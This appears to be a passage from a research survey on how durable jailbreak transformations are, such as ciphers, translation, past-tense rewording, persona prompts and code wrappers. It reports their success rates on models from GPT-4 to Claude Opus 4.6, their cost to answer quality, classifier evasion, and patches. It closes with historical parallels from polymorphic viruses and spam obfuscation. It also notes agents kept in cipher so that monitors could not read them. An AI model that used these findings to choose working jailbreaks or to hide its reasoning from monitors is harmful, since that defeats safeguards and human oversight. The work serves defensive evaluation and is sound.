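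"The Jailbreak Tax" found no clear link between how often a jailbreak succeeded and how much it reduced answer quality. The loss was also about as large on Llama 3.1 405B as on the much smaller 8B version, so using a more capable model did not reduce it.

### From Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6

Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic found the opposite on Claude. They measured how much each of their 28 jailbreaks reduced accuracy on harmless questions from five multiple-choice science tests, and also sent the jailbreaks to the deployed classifier. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked Anthropic's actual safeguards. The researchers tried ten ways of prompting for each jailbreak and kept the best result, since a determined attacker would do the same.

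Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, and Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking setting lost 7.7%. The table compares their accuracy on plain questions with their average accuracy across all 28 jailbreaks. The tests range from mostly recall to mostly reasoning, as measured by how many points models gained on plain questions when they reasoned before answering (second column).

| Test | Gain from reasoning | Haiku 4.5: plain | Haiku 4.5: jailbroken | Opus 4.6: plain | Opus 4.6: jailbroken |
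| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WMDP Bio | 1 | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| ProtocolQA | 7 | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| VCT Text | 7 | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| CloningScenarios | 17 | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | 25 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |

Across all the models, the jailbreaks reduced accuracy more on reasoning than on recall, by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio. Haiku's losses were high on every test, probably because it often failed to decode the question and so never reasoned about it. In the transcripts that Zhu and colleagues checked, successful decoding was closely associated with correct answers. They call the link between reasoning and larger losses suggestive, because they used only five tests, which also differ in other ways.

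Two thirds of the points that Opus still lost came from CloningScenarios. Without that test, its average loss would be about 3.5%. More thinking raised the relative loss on CloningScenarios from 17% to 25%, because accuracy rose by 21 points on plain questions but by only 10 or 11 under jailbreaks. The questions describe long laboratory procedures, and the typical jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens to each one. On all five tests, jailbreaks that added more tokens tended to cause larger losses. The CloningScenarios figures are rough, because scores on its plain questions move in steps of about three points, which suggests that the test has only about 33 questions.

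The disagreement with Nikolić and colleagues may come from the choice of attacks. Their methods that lowered answer quality the most used a second model to rewrite the prompt. That model was instructed to leave the question unchanged, but even the best target model would be unable to recover anything the rewrite garbled. The jailbreaks in the Claude study keep the question intact, in plain text or in a code, so a model that decodes better recovers more of it. None of the study's 28 jailbreaks is a translation, a poem or a change of tense, and the loss of answer quality from those may not shrink in the same way.

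Multiple-choice tests probably understate the loss on open-ended requests. A model that can't decode a question will still get some answers right by guessing, and in half of the prompting styles the answer choices were in plain text after the encoded question. A model asked for instructions has neither advantage. The study also covers only one family of models, and it relies on the assumption that losses on harmless biology questions carry over to harmful ones.

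### The price of getting past the classifier

Simple codes like leetspeak, Base64 and Morse code barely reduced the quality of the stronger Claude models' answers, but Anthropic's classifier rarely let them through. The complex ciphers that often got past it reduced the models' capability by about a third. The classifier also blocked some jailbreaks that badly damaged the answers. Only an automated attack, which searched for text that would mislead the classifier, evaded it almost every time with almost no loss in quality.

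The classifier catches the easy ciphers, which pushes attackers towards ones that make the answers worse. However, the evasion measurements used harmful questions and the accuracy measurements used harmless ones, so they don't show how often a single exchange both escaped the classifier and gave a correct answer.

### Longer tasks

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, using tools and sometimes handing parts of the work to other agents. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues tried nine of the jailbreaks on an internal set of agent tasks in biology research, using a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training. Performance fell by an average of 40%, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on the question-and-answer tests. ROT13 reduced performance by only 1.7%, but Morse code reduced it by 60.7%, even though it had little effect on the stronger models when they answered single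 questions.

At first, the agent decoded its instructions and did the rest of the work in plain English, which a monitor could have read, so the researchers told it to stay in the cipher throughout. Working in a cipher seems to be much harder for models than reading one. Guo and colleagues (2025), cited by Zhu and colleagues, found that models reason poorly when they have to write their reasoning in a cipher, even one they can translate accurately.

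The agent still often slipped back into plain text, keeping to the code in between 27.5% and 76.5% of its turns, depending on the cipher. The 40% loss therefore reflects only partial obedience to the instruction. The loss might be larger if the agent obeyed fully, and smaller if an attacker put more work into adapting the jailbreaks. Each jailbreak was also tested on only 30 tasks, so the figures for individual ciphers are uncertain.

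### Can a developer rely on the tax?

The case for relying on this loss of quality as a defense is that an unreliable answer is of little use to someone who can't tell which parts are wrong. This matters most for long procedures, where one bad step can ruin the result. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and the steps are independent, it gets ten in a row right about 60% of the time. At 85% per step, that falls to about 20%. Retrying helps less with mistakes than with refusals, because a plausible mistake is harder to notice. Someone who doesn't know enough to do the task without the model may also not know enough to check its work.

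Even at its strongest, this protection is uneven, because accuracy matters a great deal in a laboratory protocol but much less in a threatening letter or propaganda, which can do harm even when clumsily written. An attacker who can recognize a good answer can also try several jailbreaks and keep the best result. Choosing the best result from all 37 jailbreaks for each StrongREJECT request would have given an average score of 0.95 on GPT-4o, although the two strongest kinds of jailbreak, which aren't encodings, probably account for much of that.

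The more serious weakness is that a given cipher lowers answer quality less as models improve. In 2024, Bowen and colleagues advised researchers to spend less effort on "empty jailbreaks", and gave Base64 as an example. That was reasonable when using Base64 made GPT-4o score worse than guessing. By 2026, the stronger Claude models could answer Base64 questions with almost no loss in quality. The tests were different, and some of the earlier ones also required answers in Base64, but advice based on the size of the loss was clearly out of date.

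A percentage loss also doesn't show how good the jailbroken model's answers still are. Under the average jailbreak, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking still did better on all five tests than Sonnet 4.5 did on plain questions. An attacker who accepts the loss on a new model can therefore get better answers than an older model would give with no restrictions.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that a safety case, a developer's argument that a model is safe enough to release, shouldn't count on jailbreaks making the model much less capable. Agents may be an exception, since their capability losses in the tests were large even on Opus 4.6. But a developer who leaves a cipher unpatched because it makes answers worse would have to measure that effect again with every new model.

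## Patches and re-tests on later models

Developers can't rely on a cipher to make a model's answers worse, so they have to patch the attack. A patch is a change to training, filters or text handling that stops a known attack from working.

The most direct patch is to train the model on examples of the attack paired with refusals, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion did with past-tense requests in their own experiment. A filter blocks the prompt or the answer without changing the model, and normalization cleans up the text before the model reads it, which is how OpenAI deals with tag characters. A developer can also replace the model with a successor, which may resist an old attack because it was trained to, or just because it is better at recognizing harm in any form. Companies can also suspend the accounts of people who keep sending jailbreaks. This fits the definition of a patch only loosely,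 because the prompt still works for everyone else, but it makes it harder to try the same request hundreds of times.

None of these changes reaches an open model that someone has already downloaded. This is bad for safety, but it makes the downloaded copy useful for measurement. If an attack's success rate falls on an unchanged copy of Llama 2, the drop must come from a change in the test.

### Why fixes are hard to date

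A company can change a hosted model without telling anyone. Some model names refer to whichever version is current, so the same name can lead to different models at different times. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice through such a name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Companies also withdraw old versions, so nobody can then repeat the original test.

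Companies seldom name the attacks they have fixed, and much of the patching happens in private. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies describes how his team found attacks, reported them to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped fix them. Outsiders mostly have to infer a patch from an attack's failures. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) compared successive versions of DAN, a popular persona prompt, found that the older ones worked less often, and concluded that OpenAI had gradually begun to block them. But people had kept revising DAN to make it stronger, so the older versions may have been weaker from the start.

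An early study avoided this problem by testing one prompt on two versions of the same model. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, sent 100 sensitive questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both plainly and with the AIM persona. They labelled every answer to the plain questions by hand. These are the shares of questions that got a direct answer:

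| Model | Plain: March | Plain: June | AIM: March | AIM: June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 21% | 5% | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2% | 8% | 100% | 96% |

Between March and June, AIM lost more than half its effect on GPT-4 but almost none on GPT-3.5. The researchers think OpenAI probably added a stronger safety layer to GPT-4. But they also found that GPT-4 became much worse at following harmless instructions, which allows another explanation. It followed an instruction to put its answer in square brackets 99.5% of the time in March but 0.5% in June, mostly because it changed the capitalization. A persona prompt is a long set of instructions, so a model that follows instructions less closely may also drop the persona.

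The comparison is still more informative than most, because the questions and settings stayed the same. Comparing across studies is much riskier. Yong and colleagues also tried AIM on the June version of GPT-4 and got a rate of 56% on English requests, while Deng and colleagues got 28%. So a rate can double or halve between studies without any change to the model.

### Four explanations for a falling rate

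An attack's success rate can fall because the model has learned to refuse, because an outside filter blocks the exchange, because the model can't read the input, or because the judge has become stricter. The earlier formula for the capability floor extends to all four:

ASR ≈ (1 − f) × d × c × s

Here f is the share of requests a filter blocks, d is the share of the rest that the model can read, c is the share of those it answers, and s is the share of the answers the judge counts as successes. If f is 0, d is 0.9, c is 0.8 and s is 0.9, the success rate is 65%. The rate falls to 8% if c alone drops to 0.1, if d or s alone drops to about 0.11, or if a filter starts blocking seven requests in eight.

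A researcher can separate most of these causes by sending harmless requests through the same transformation. If the harmful requests were in Base64, the control might be a Base64 question about baking bread.

| Cause of the fall | Response to harmful requests | Response to harmless requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model refuses harmful content | Refusals | Good answers |
| The model refuses anything in that form | Refusals | Refusals |
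| A filter blocks harmful content | Blocked | Good answers |
| A filter blocks anything in that form | Blocked | Blocked |
| The model can't read the input | Off-topic replies | Off-topic replies |
| The judge is stricter | Much the same answers as before | Good answers |

The control is most useful for testing whether the model can still read the input and whether a patch reacts to content or form. It can't always distinguish a refusal by the model from a block by a filter, since a service may show the same message for both. Telling them apart requires access to the model without its filter. To rule out a change of judge as the cause of a different result, researchers need to keep the old answers and score them again with the new judge.

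*Do Anything Now* (2023) tested persona prompts from online communities on three versions of GPT-3.5. The prompts from the major communities worked about equally well on the March and June versions but lost their effect on the November one, while the success rate for requests without a jailbreak stayed about the same. As a harmless control, the researchers put questions such as the sum of 1 and 1 into the prompts that had stopped working, and the November version refused those too. The researchers suspect an undisclosed safeguard, and the results suggest that OpenAI had targeted the prompts themselves. Three prompts from smaller communities still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

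Researchers can also learn from how attacks fail. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) sorts failed answers into rejected, irrelevant, unhelpful and incorrect, and found that unhelpful answers were a common reason for failure. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) counts refusals and misunderstandings separately. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied 3.9% of the time in one of its cipher attacks and 5.4% of the time with picture riddles, but it refused 95% of the cipher prompts and misunderstood 68% of the riddles. A later model that is better at riddles might comply more often, so the low rate for riddles is much weaker evidence of safety.

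### The same answers under different judges

The choice of judge can change an attack's measured success more than a patch does. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compared eight attacks, and translation into low-resource languages ranked first under two judges and last under a third. The middle of translation's three scores was 62.7%, from a judge model trained for the task.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, studied the problem more systematically. They applied 11 jailbreaks to 60 harmful questions, sent the results to GPT-4o mini, and discarded the obvious refusals. People labelled the remaining 330 answers, counting an answer as a success only if it understood the harmful question and answered it completely. Only 73 did, or 22%. The researchers then gave the same answers to judges from earlier papers. The accuracy figures they report imply these success rates:

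| Judge | Share of answers counted as successes |
| --- | --- |
| JailbreakRadar | 92% |
| The past-tense study's judge | 42% |
| HarmBench's prompted judge | 34% |
| Human labels | 22% |
| JailMeter | 22% |
| StrongREJECT | 8% |
| Refusal keywords plus Llama Guard | 0% |

Replacing the first judge with the last would lower the result from 92% to zero with no change in the answers. Keeping the same instructions doesn't prevent such shifts. When the researchers ran StrongREJECT's instructions on GPT-5.1 instead of an older model, it recognized none of the successful answers.

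JailMeter first picks out the parts of an answer that bear on the original question, so that stories, code and other padding don't distract the judge. It revises the selection until this score stops improving:

quality = relevance − β × (1 − conciseness)

where β sets the penalty for leaving in irrelevant text. It agreed with the human labels 97% of the time. Part of its lead comes from the choice of yardstick, since JailMeter uses the same definition of success as the people who labelled the answers and some of its rivals, including StrongREJECT, don't.

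For the re-tests, Huang, Zhang and colleagues used a smaller model trained to imitate JailMeter, which was 95% accurate. They ran the 11 jailbreaks against four Llama and eight GPT models, in order of release. Success rates generally fell from older to newer models, most clearly within a family. Smaller models were sometimes more resistant than larger ones because they couldn't follow the complicated prompts, another example of the capability floor.

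The same judge scored every model, so a change of judge can't explain the trend. How the researchers built the prompts might explain part of it. They produced one prompt for each question and method, using Llama 2 7B or GPT-4o mini when a method needed a target or helper model. Jailbreaks that are normally adapted to the model under attack were therefore not adapted to the newer models. Rewording into the past tense doesn't depend on the target, but the researchers used only one rewording per question, while Andriushchenko and Flammarion had allowed twenty attempts per request.

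Some jailbreaks also did much worse than their inventors had reported, particularly methods that restate a request or break it up. Huang, Zhang and colleagues explain that the rewritten request can differ in meaning from the original, so the model answers a different question without refusing. A lenient judge counts that answer as a success, so the lower success rate in a re-test with a strict judge can look like evidence of a patch.

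### Thirty attacks on ten models

A re-test can also fail because the researcher copied the attack badly. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents read jailbreak papers and write working versions of 30 attacks. They first tested each version under the original paper's conditions. The average difference from the published success rate was close to zero, but individual attacks scored up to 16 points lower or 20 points higher, with a typical gap of 5.7 points.

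Researchers compared two versions of each of five attacks, one written from the paper alone and one written from the paper and the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it. For one of the five, SATA's method of replacing a hidden word with a description, the success rate was 35 percentage points lower without the code. Someone who worked only from the paper could easily have concluded that the developer had patched the attack.

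The reproduced past-tense attack succeeded 83.9% of the time on GPT-4o, compared with 88% in the original study, a difference well within the usual gap between reproductions and original results. In a closer check of three requests, the reproduction and the original succeeded on the same two, and both used all twenty attempts on the third. The agents used Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, so the attack still worked on GPT-4o at least 16 months after publication. If the researchers used a dated version of GPT-4o, OpenAI may have deliberately left that version unpatched and focused on its successors.

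They then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge. The average success rate was 78.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 74.5% on GPT-4o, 29.5% on GPT-5.1 and 9.13% on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Because the attacks, requests and judge were the same, these differences must come from the models or from filters around them. GPT-5.1 understands difficult text better than GPT-3.5 does, so its lower average is unlikely to come from failing to understand the prompts.

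The averages hide large differences between attacks. On GPT-5.1, methods that encode or hide the request succeeded 26.0% of the time, while "formal wrappers", which turn the request into code, a database query, an equation or a structured document, succeeded 65.2% of the time. The 65.2% average is rough because only three of the 30 attacks are formal wrappers.

The 26.0% average is also misleading because two attacks account for most of it. In the slides for their conference talk, Fang and colleagues list eleven attacks in that group. The two that raise the average, with success rates of 94% and 90%, are versions of JAIL-CON, a 2025 method that mixes the words of the request with those of a second task. The other nine must have averaged only about 11%. One of these, Alphabet Index Mapping, which encodes letters as numbers, never succeeded on GPT-5.1, though it had worked on at least half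 of the requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The slides also limit how high the past-tense attack's success rate on GPT-5.1 could be. They group it with four other attacks that try several independent versions of a prompt, and the five had an average success rate of 50.9%. Subtracting the rates for the two versions of JAIL-CON from the five attacks' total leaves about 70 percentage points for the past-tense attack and the other two combined. The past-tense attack therefore worked on at most about 70% of requests, and it would reach that rate only if the other two never worked. GPT-5.1 probably resists it better than GPT-4o does, but the improvement could be modest or nearly complete.

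Two attacks from 2023, DeepInception and TAP, also never succeeded against GPT-5.1. An attack's age doesn't predict the results very well, although these two failures might suggest that OpenAI patches attacks some time after publication. AIR, a formal wrapper from 2024, still succeeded 78% of the time, and Alphabet Index Mapping dates from 2025.

GPT-OSS-120B's protection was uneven. Half of the attacks never worked on it, and formal wrappers had an average success rate of 2.1%. But Mousetrap, which scrambles the request and gives the steps for restoring it, succeeded 82% of the time. It accounts for nearly a third of the model's average attack success rate. A test without Mousetrap would have made GPT-OSS-120B look almost immune to encoded requests.

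These rates may flatter the newer models somewhat, because AdvBench is old and familiar.

### Disguises under one budget

*Jailbreak Foundry* gave each attack the number of attempts used in its original paper, so some attacks had more chances to succeed than others. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) gave every attack of a given type the same number of attempts. They also sent the plain requests that many times, which few studies do. Each disguise had up to 36 attempts on each of 100 JailbreakBench requests, and it counted as successful on a request if any attempt worked. Luo and Han turned off reasoning in the target models.

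| Attack | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request | 9% | 26% | 63% | 8% | 6% |
| Translation (MultiJail) | 71% | 88% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Flipped text | 58% | 81% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Code completion (CodeAttack) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 24% |
| Request within a longer series (SequentialBreak) | 97% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 60% |

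Translating requests worked as a jailbreak 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 but never on GPT-4o, where reversing the text still worked on four in five requests. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted both methods but was still vulnerable to requests presented as code to complete or as one item in a series.

The zeros for translation should be treated with some caution. Zhang, Patel and colleagues found that GPT models gave unsafe answers to 4% to 7% of MultiJail requests on average, so 36 attempts at each of 100 requests should have produced a few successes. The two studies used different requests and judges, which may explain the conflict. Both models also answered more requests in plain English than in translation, which is odd. They may refuse translated requests more readily, or some of their answers may have been too poor to count. Testing them on harmless translated questions would help settle this, and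 harmless flipped questions could show whether Claude refuses flipped text or can't read it.

The same study tested persona prompts, with five attempts per request. On GPT-3.5, AIM succeeded 2% of the time, down from 96% in June 2023. Plain requests succeeded 46% of the time, so adding the jailbreak made the model much less likely to comply. This is what one would expect if OpenAI had patched the prompt and not the behaviour, and it is consistent with the refusals of simple arithmetic in *Do Anything Now*.

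### The newest models

Reports on the most recent tests describe families of attacks more often than single transformations. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026, nothing the testers tried worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and they found no such jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. They did jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the costs differed by a factor of more than a hundred. A transformation that no longer works on one company's models may therefore still work on another's.

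Later models can also be more vulnerable than their predecessors. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, a single persuasive message succeeded in 0.42% of attempts on Claude Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. Persuasion isn't a fixed rewrite, and the study didn't test its six fixed rewrites on Fable 5.1. Those rewrites almost never worked on Fable 5, but the increase in successful persuasion makes it unwise to assume that Fable 5.1 resists them as well as Fable 5 did.

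### How long each transformation lasted

The table below separates the dates of successful attack tests from the dates of repairs. A successful test shows that the attack still worked on that date, which gives a minimum lifetime. Dating a repair requires a statement from the developer or tests just before and just after the change. For nearly every transformation, no repair date is public.

Each minimum lifetime runs from the attack's publication to the release of the newest hosted model on which it still worked at least 10% of the time. The attack lasted at least that long because nobody can have tested a model before its release. There are two exceptions. The end date for the past-tense attack is the release of Gemini 3 Pro, which the re-testers used as a tool, and the end date for tag characters is when Google refused to fix Gemini. An attack may have stopped working much sooner on other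 companies' models.

| Transformation | First published | Early result | Latest re-tests | Lasted at least | Date of fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base64 | July 2023 | GPT-4: 34% | Claude Haiku 4.5 with classifiers: 0% | 10 months (Gemini 1.5 Flash) | Unknown |
| ROT13 | July 2023 | GPT-4: 16% | Claude Haiku 4.5 with classifiers: 0% | 10 months (GPT-4o) | Unknown |
| Translation into Zulu | October 2023 | GPT-4: 53% | GPT-4o: 10% or less; DeepSeek-V3: 17% | 14 months (DeepSeek-V3) | Unknown |
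| Tag characters | January 2024 | ChatGPT followed hidden text | GPT-5.2: 0%; Claude Opus 4: 43%, mostly with hints | 21 months (Gemini) | OpenAI: by 2025; Amazon: August 8, 2025; Google: declined |
| ASCII art | February 2024 | GPT-4: 16%; Gemini Pro: 60% | GPT-5.2: 0.3%; Gemini 3 Pro: 13% | 21 months (Gemini 3 Pro) | Unknown |
| Past tense | July 2024 | GPT-4o: 88% | GPT-4o: 84%; GPT-5.1: 70% or less | 16 months (GPT-4o) | Unknown |
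| Mathematics | September 2024 | Average of 13 models: 74% | GPT-5: 13–52%; Gemini 3 Flash: 58–70% | 15 months (Gemini 3 Flash) | Unknown |
| New cipher for each request | October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 86% | Three small open models: 2–23% with eight letters changed | No re-test on a later hosted model | Unknown |
| Automatic verse | November 2025 | Average of 25 models: 43% | Qwen3-14B: 47% | Too recent to say | Unknown |

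## Polymorphic viruses and obfuscated spam

The public record on these jailbreaks covers little more than three years. Virus writers and spammers also used easy rewrites to get past pattern matching, and their contests with filter developers lasted much longer.

### From signatures to emulators

A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs. The earliest viruses made identical copies, so they were easy to find. As Nachenberg (1997) explains in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution*, a researcher picked out a signature, a sequence of bytes that appeared in every copy of the virus and was unique to it, and the antivirus program searched files for it.

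Virus writers responded with encryption. An encrypted virus consists of a scrambled body and a short routine that unscrambles it, and most such viruses used a new key for each copy. Nachenberg illustrates this with a Caesar shift, moving the letters in instructions for sending a fax by one place in the first copy and by two in the second. Signatures taken from the body no longer matched, so researchers took them from the decryption routine, which was the same in every copy and had to stay unencrypted for the computer to run it. Many routines had only 10 to 15 distinctive bytes, and signatures that short were more likely to match harmless programs, so scanners confirmed a match by trying a few simple ways of decrypting the body.

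A polymorphic virus changes the decryption routine too. It carries a mutation engine, which generates a new routine for each copy, using different instructions to do the same job. The 1260 virus of 1990 was an early example, and a virus writer known as Dark Avenger soon released the Mutation Engine, which others could add to their own viruses. By Nachenberg's account, the more complex engines could generate about 10²⁷ different routines. Antivirus companies at first wrote a separate detection program for each engine. Each program took a trained researcher days or months to write, and it often slowed the scanner and raised false alarms.

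The better solution was generic decryption, in which the scanner lets the virus unpack itself:

1. The scanner loads the suspect program into an emulator, a simulated computer where the program can do no damage.
2. The program runs there as it would on a real machine. If it contains a polymorphic virus, the decryption routine restores the body.
3. At intervals, the scanner searches the parts of memory that the program has changed for signatures of known virus bodies.

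The complexity of the encryption hardly matters, because the virus has to decrypt itself before it can spread. Nachenberg reports that researchers could now add a new polymorphic virus to the scanner in minutes or hours, while a virus writer might spend weeks or months on a mutation engine.

Generic decryption still relies on a list, but the list contains virus bodies instead of disguises. The technique can therefore recognize a known virus in a disguise nobody has seen before, but not a new virus.

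### How virus writers responded

An emulator has to stop at some point, since most files are clean and users won't wait. Nachenberg estimates that running every program for five minutes would catch almost all polymorphic viruses but make the scanner too slow to use. If the scanner stopped after 15 instructions, a virus could avoid detection by starting with instructions that do nothing.

Virus writers could also exploit differences between the emulator and the real computer. A decryption routine written for Intel's 80286 chip might not run properly in an emulator of the later 80486. Emulating every file on each of about 20 types of processor would catch such a virus but would make the scanner unusably slow. Later viruses checked for signs of an emulator and did nothing suspicious if they found any.

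Metamorphic viruses went further by rewriting their whole code for each copy. They don't need an encrypted body, so running one in an emulator doesn't reveal a fixed sequence of bytes to search for.

| Type of virus | What changes in each copy | What stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | Nothing | The whole virus |
| Encrypted | The scrambled body | The decryption routine, and the body once unpacked |
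| Polymorphic | The scrambled body and the decryption routine | The body once unpacked |
| Metamorphic | All the code | What the code does |

### Can anyone list the decoders?

Attackers who break into computers over a network often use shellcode, code they inject into a running program through a flaw. They can encrypt the shellcode and put a decoder of 30 to 50 bytes in front of it. In *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode*, Song, Locasto and colleagues (2007) investigated whether such decoders are similar enough for a set of signatures or a statistical model to cover them.

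They first ran one piece of shellcode through six polymorphic engines, 10,000 times each, and measured how much the decoders varied. Treating each decoder of n bytes as a point in n dimensions, they calculated

variation = (1/n) · Σᵢ √λᵢ

propagation = (1 − η/n) · (average distance between two decoders)

Here the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the decoders' covariance matrix, which measure how widely the points spread in each direction, and η is the number of bytes that never change. The distance excludes differences that come only from rotating the order of the bytes. An engine's score is the product of variation and propagation, divided by the same product for random bytes.

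The scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.91, where 1 means that the decoders vary as much as random data. The engine ADMmutate scored highest. Another engine, CLET, scored 0.63, but all its decoders contained the same nine bytes, so a single signature would have caught them. A fairly high score doesn't guarantee that an engine is hard to detect. Song and colleagues easily fixed CLET's weakness by using ADMmutate to hide its decoder, which left only four constant bytes, too few for a useful signature.

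Their second experiment searched for short pieces of code that behave like decoders. There are 2⁸⁰ strings of ten bytes, far too many to test, so they used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best candidates. It started from about 45,000 strings taken from existing attack tools. A program in an emulator checked whether each candidate modified code near itself in memory. After several weeks the search had found about two million different sequences, with no sign of running out. Their bytes were spread almost evenly over the possible values, so a statistical filter would have little to learn from them.

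Song and colleagues conclude that defenders would need on the order of 2²⁴⁰ signatures to cover decoders of thirty bytes. That is the number of all possible thirty-byte strings, so it is better read as an upper limit than as a count of working decoders. Two million sequences are a tiny sample of the 2⁸⁰ possible ones, and code that modifies itself isn't necessarily a complete decoder. Listing decoders would still be a poor defense if the true number were far smaller, because even two million signatures would be impractical and an attacker could keep generating more decoders.

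The experiment also gives some support to generic decryption, because the researchers' own checking program recognized all two million sequences by what they did when run, without signatures. Polychronakis, Anagnostakis and Markatos (2006), in *Network-level polymorphic shellcode detection using emulation*, had already used emulation to detect such code in network traffic.

Song and colleagues recommend modeling normal traffic instead and treating everything else as suspicious. They also show that an attacker might defeat this approach with padding. About 200 bytes was enough to make their shellcode match the byte frequencies of a simulated server's normal traffic. They suggest keeping the profile secret and sending unusual traffic to a closely monitored copy of the server. A false alarm would then only delay a legitimate request.

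### Misspelled words and hidden text

Early spam filters counted words such as "free" and "Viagra" as evidence of spam, so spammers disguised them. They wrote "V1@gra", replaced letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, or put an invisible HTML comment in the middle of a word. The recipient's mail program still displayed a word split by a comment as a whole, but the filter found two meaningless fragments. Spammers also hid ordinary words in the message, for example in white text on a white background, to make it look legitimate to the filter.

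A filter can undo the HTML tricks by working out what the recipient will see and checking that, much as Unicode normalization does for look-alike characters. Misspellings are harder to undo. One rule in SpamAssassin, a free and widely used spam filter, listed four misspellings of Viagra. If each of the word's six letters has five possible forms, the word can be spelled 15,625 ways. American Scientist's *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* compares the problem to immunity, since a body that relied on a fixed list of threats would have no resistance to a new one.

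### Which tricks died out

In *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques*, Pu and Webb (2006) used 495 of SpamAssassin's tests to follow spammers' techniques over several years. Each test detects one feature of a message, such as a particular kind of hidden text. Pu and Webb sorted the tests by how often each one matched over time. In *Spam Construction Trends*, Irwin and Friedman later repeated the study on 169,274 messages from South Africa, collected between 2003 and 2007.

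| Trend | Meaning | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction | Matches fell to zero or nearly zero | 48% of tests | 51% |
| Co-existence | Matches continued to the end of the study | 13% | 31% |
| Complex | Matches varied a lot or followed a mixed pattern | 39% | 18% |

Both studies put about half of the tests in the extinct group, but the agreement may be partly coincidence. Pu and Webb didn't publish their sorting rules, so Irwin and Friedman had to devise their own. These count a test as extinct if it hardly ever matched. The two studies also used different versions of SpamAssassin.

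A test can go extinct while the trick behind it is still in use. If spammers switch from "Viagara" to "V1agra", a rule for the first spelling stops matching even though they are still misspelling the word. Irwin and Friedman suggest that most extinctions happened this way, with each technique changing until its test no longer matched it. Re-tests of jailbreaks have the same problem, because a close variant of a cipher may still work even when the cipher itself has a success rate of zero.

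In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) looked at whether the filters had caused the changes. They ran six releases of SpamAssassin, from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages collected between 1998 and 2010. Each release matched the most features in spam from around the time it came out. Every release then became less effective, except the newest, which was too recent to judge. To keep up, SpamAssassin's developers added 1,088 rules and removed 1,268 between the first and last of these releases.

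The table shows how common some techniques were before and after SpamAssassin began to detect them:

| Feature of the message | Detected from | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invalid message ID imitating Microsoft Outlook | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer's name contains its numeric address | 2007 | 2% | 9% |

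Most techniques became less common after they were detected, but not always clearly because of SpamAssassin. HTML obfuscation began to decline at the end of 2003, months before SpamAssassin's first rules against it appeared in June 2004. Calais Guerra and colleagues take the decline as support for Pu and Webb's view that filters drove the technique out. If they are right, other filters must have started the decline.

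Persistence is also hard to interpret. SpamAssassin adds up points from all the rules a message matches and normally blocks it at five points, so a spammer can keep using a detected technique if the total stays low. Five of the ten persistent techniques the researchers list concern the name that the sending computer gives for itself. These five probably became more common because spammers were sending more mail from infected home computers, not because the names helped evade filters.

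Spammers also kept sending messages that good filters caught. One group of messages made up 36% of all the spam and almost half of the spam at the end of the study, even though the two newest releases recognized at least 99% of it. Many recipients presumably had old filters or none. Other spammers may have gone back to a technique from 2006 after the 2009 release became worse at detecting it. Developers who save effort by retiring an old defence, such as a spam rule or a set of encoded requests in a model's refusal training, risk attackers returning to the technique it blocked.

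### Putting the message in a picture

In 2006 many spammers stopped disguising their words and put the whole message in an image. The security company Kaspersky named graphics as a distinguishing feature of that year's spam. *The Fight Against V1 at gra (and Other Spam)* (Zeller, 2006) describes image messages that promoted cheap shares. It calls the method somewhat desperate because the images took more bandwidth, so spammers could send fewer messages.

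Filters could respond with optical character recognition, which converts a picture of text back into text. Like generic decryption, this removes the disguise before the filter checks the content. But it works well only on clean images. According to eWeek's *The Spammers Strike Back*, spammers could add specks, change the colours inside letters or distort the letters' shapes, so that people could read the message but the software couldn't. Varying the image for each message also defeated filters that looked for exact copies. Thomas and Samosseiko's *The game goes on* reports that randomized images and HTML tricks were still getting past content filters in 2006.

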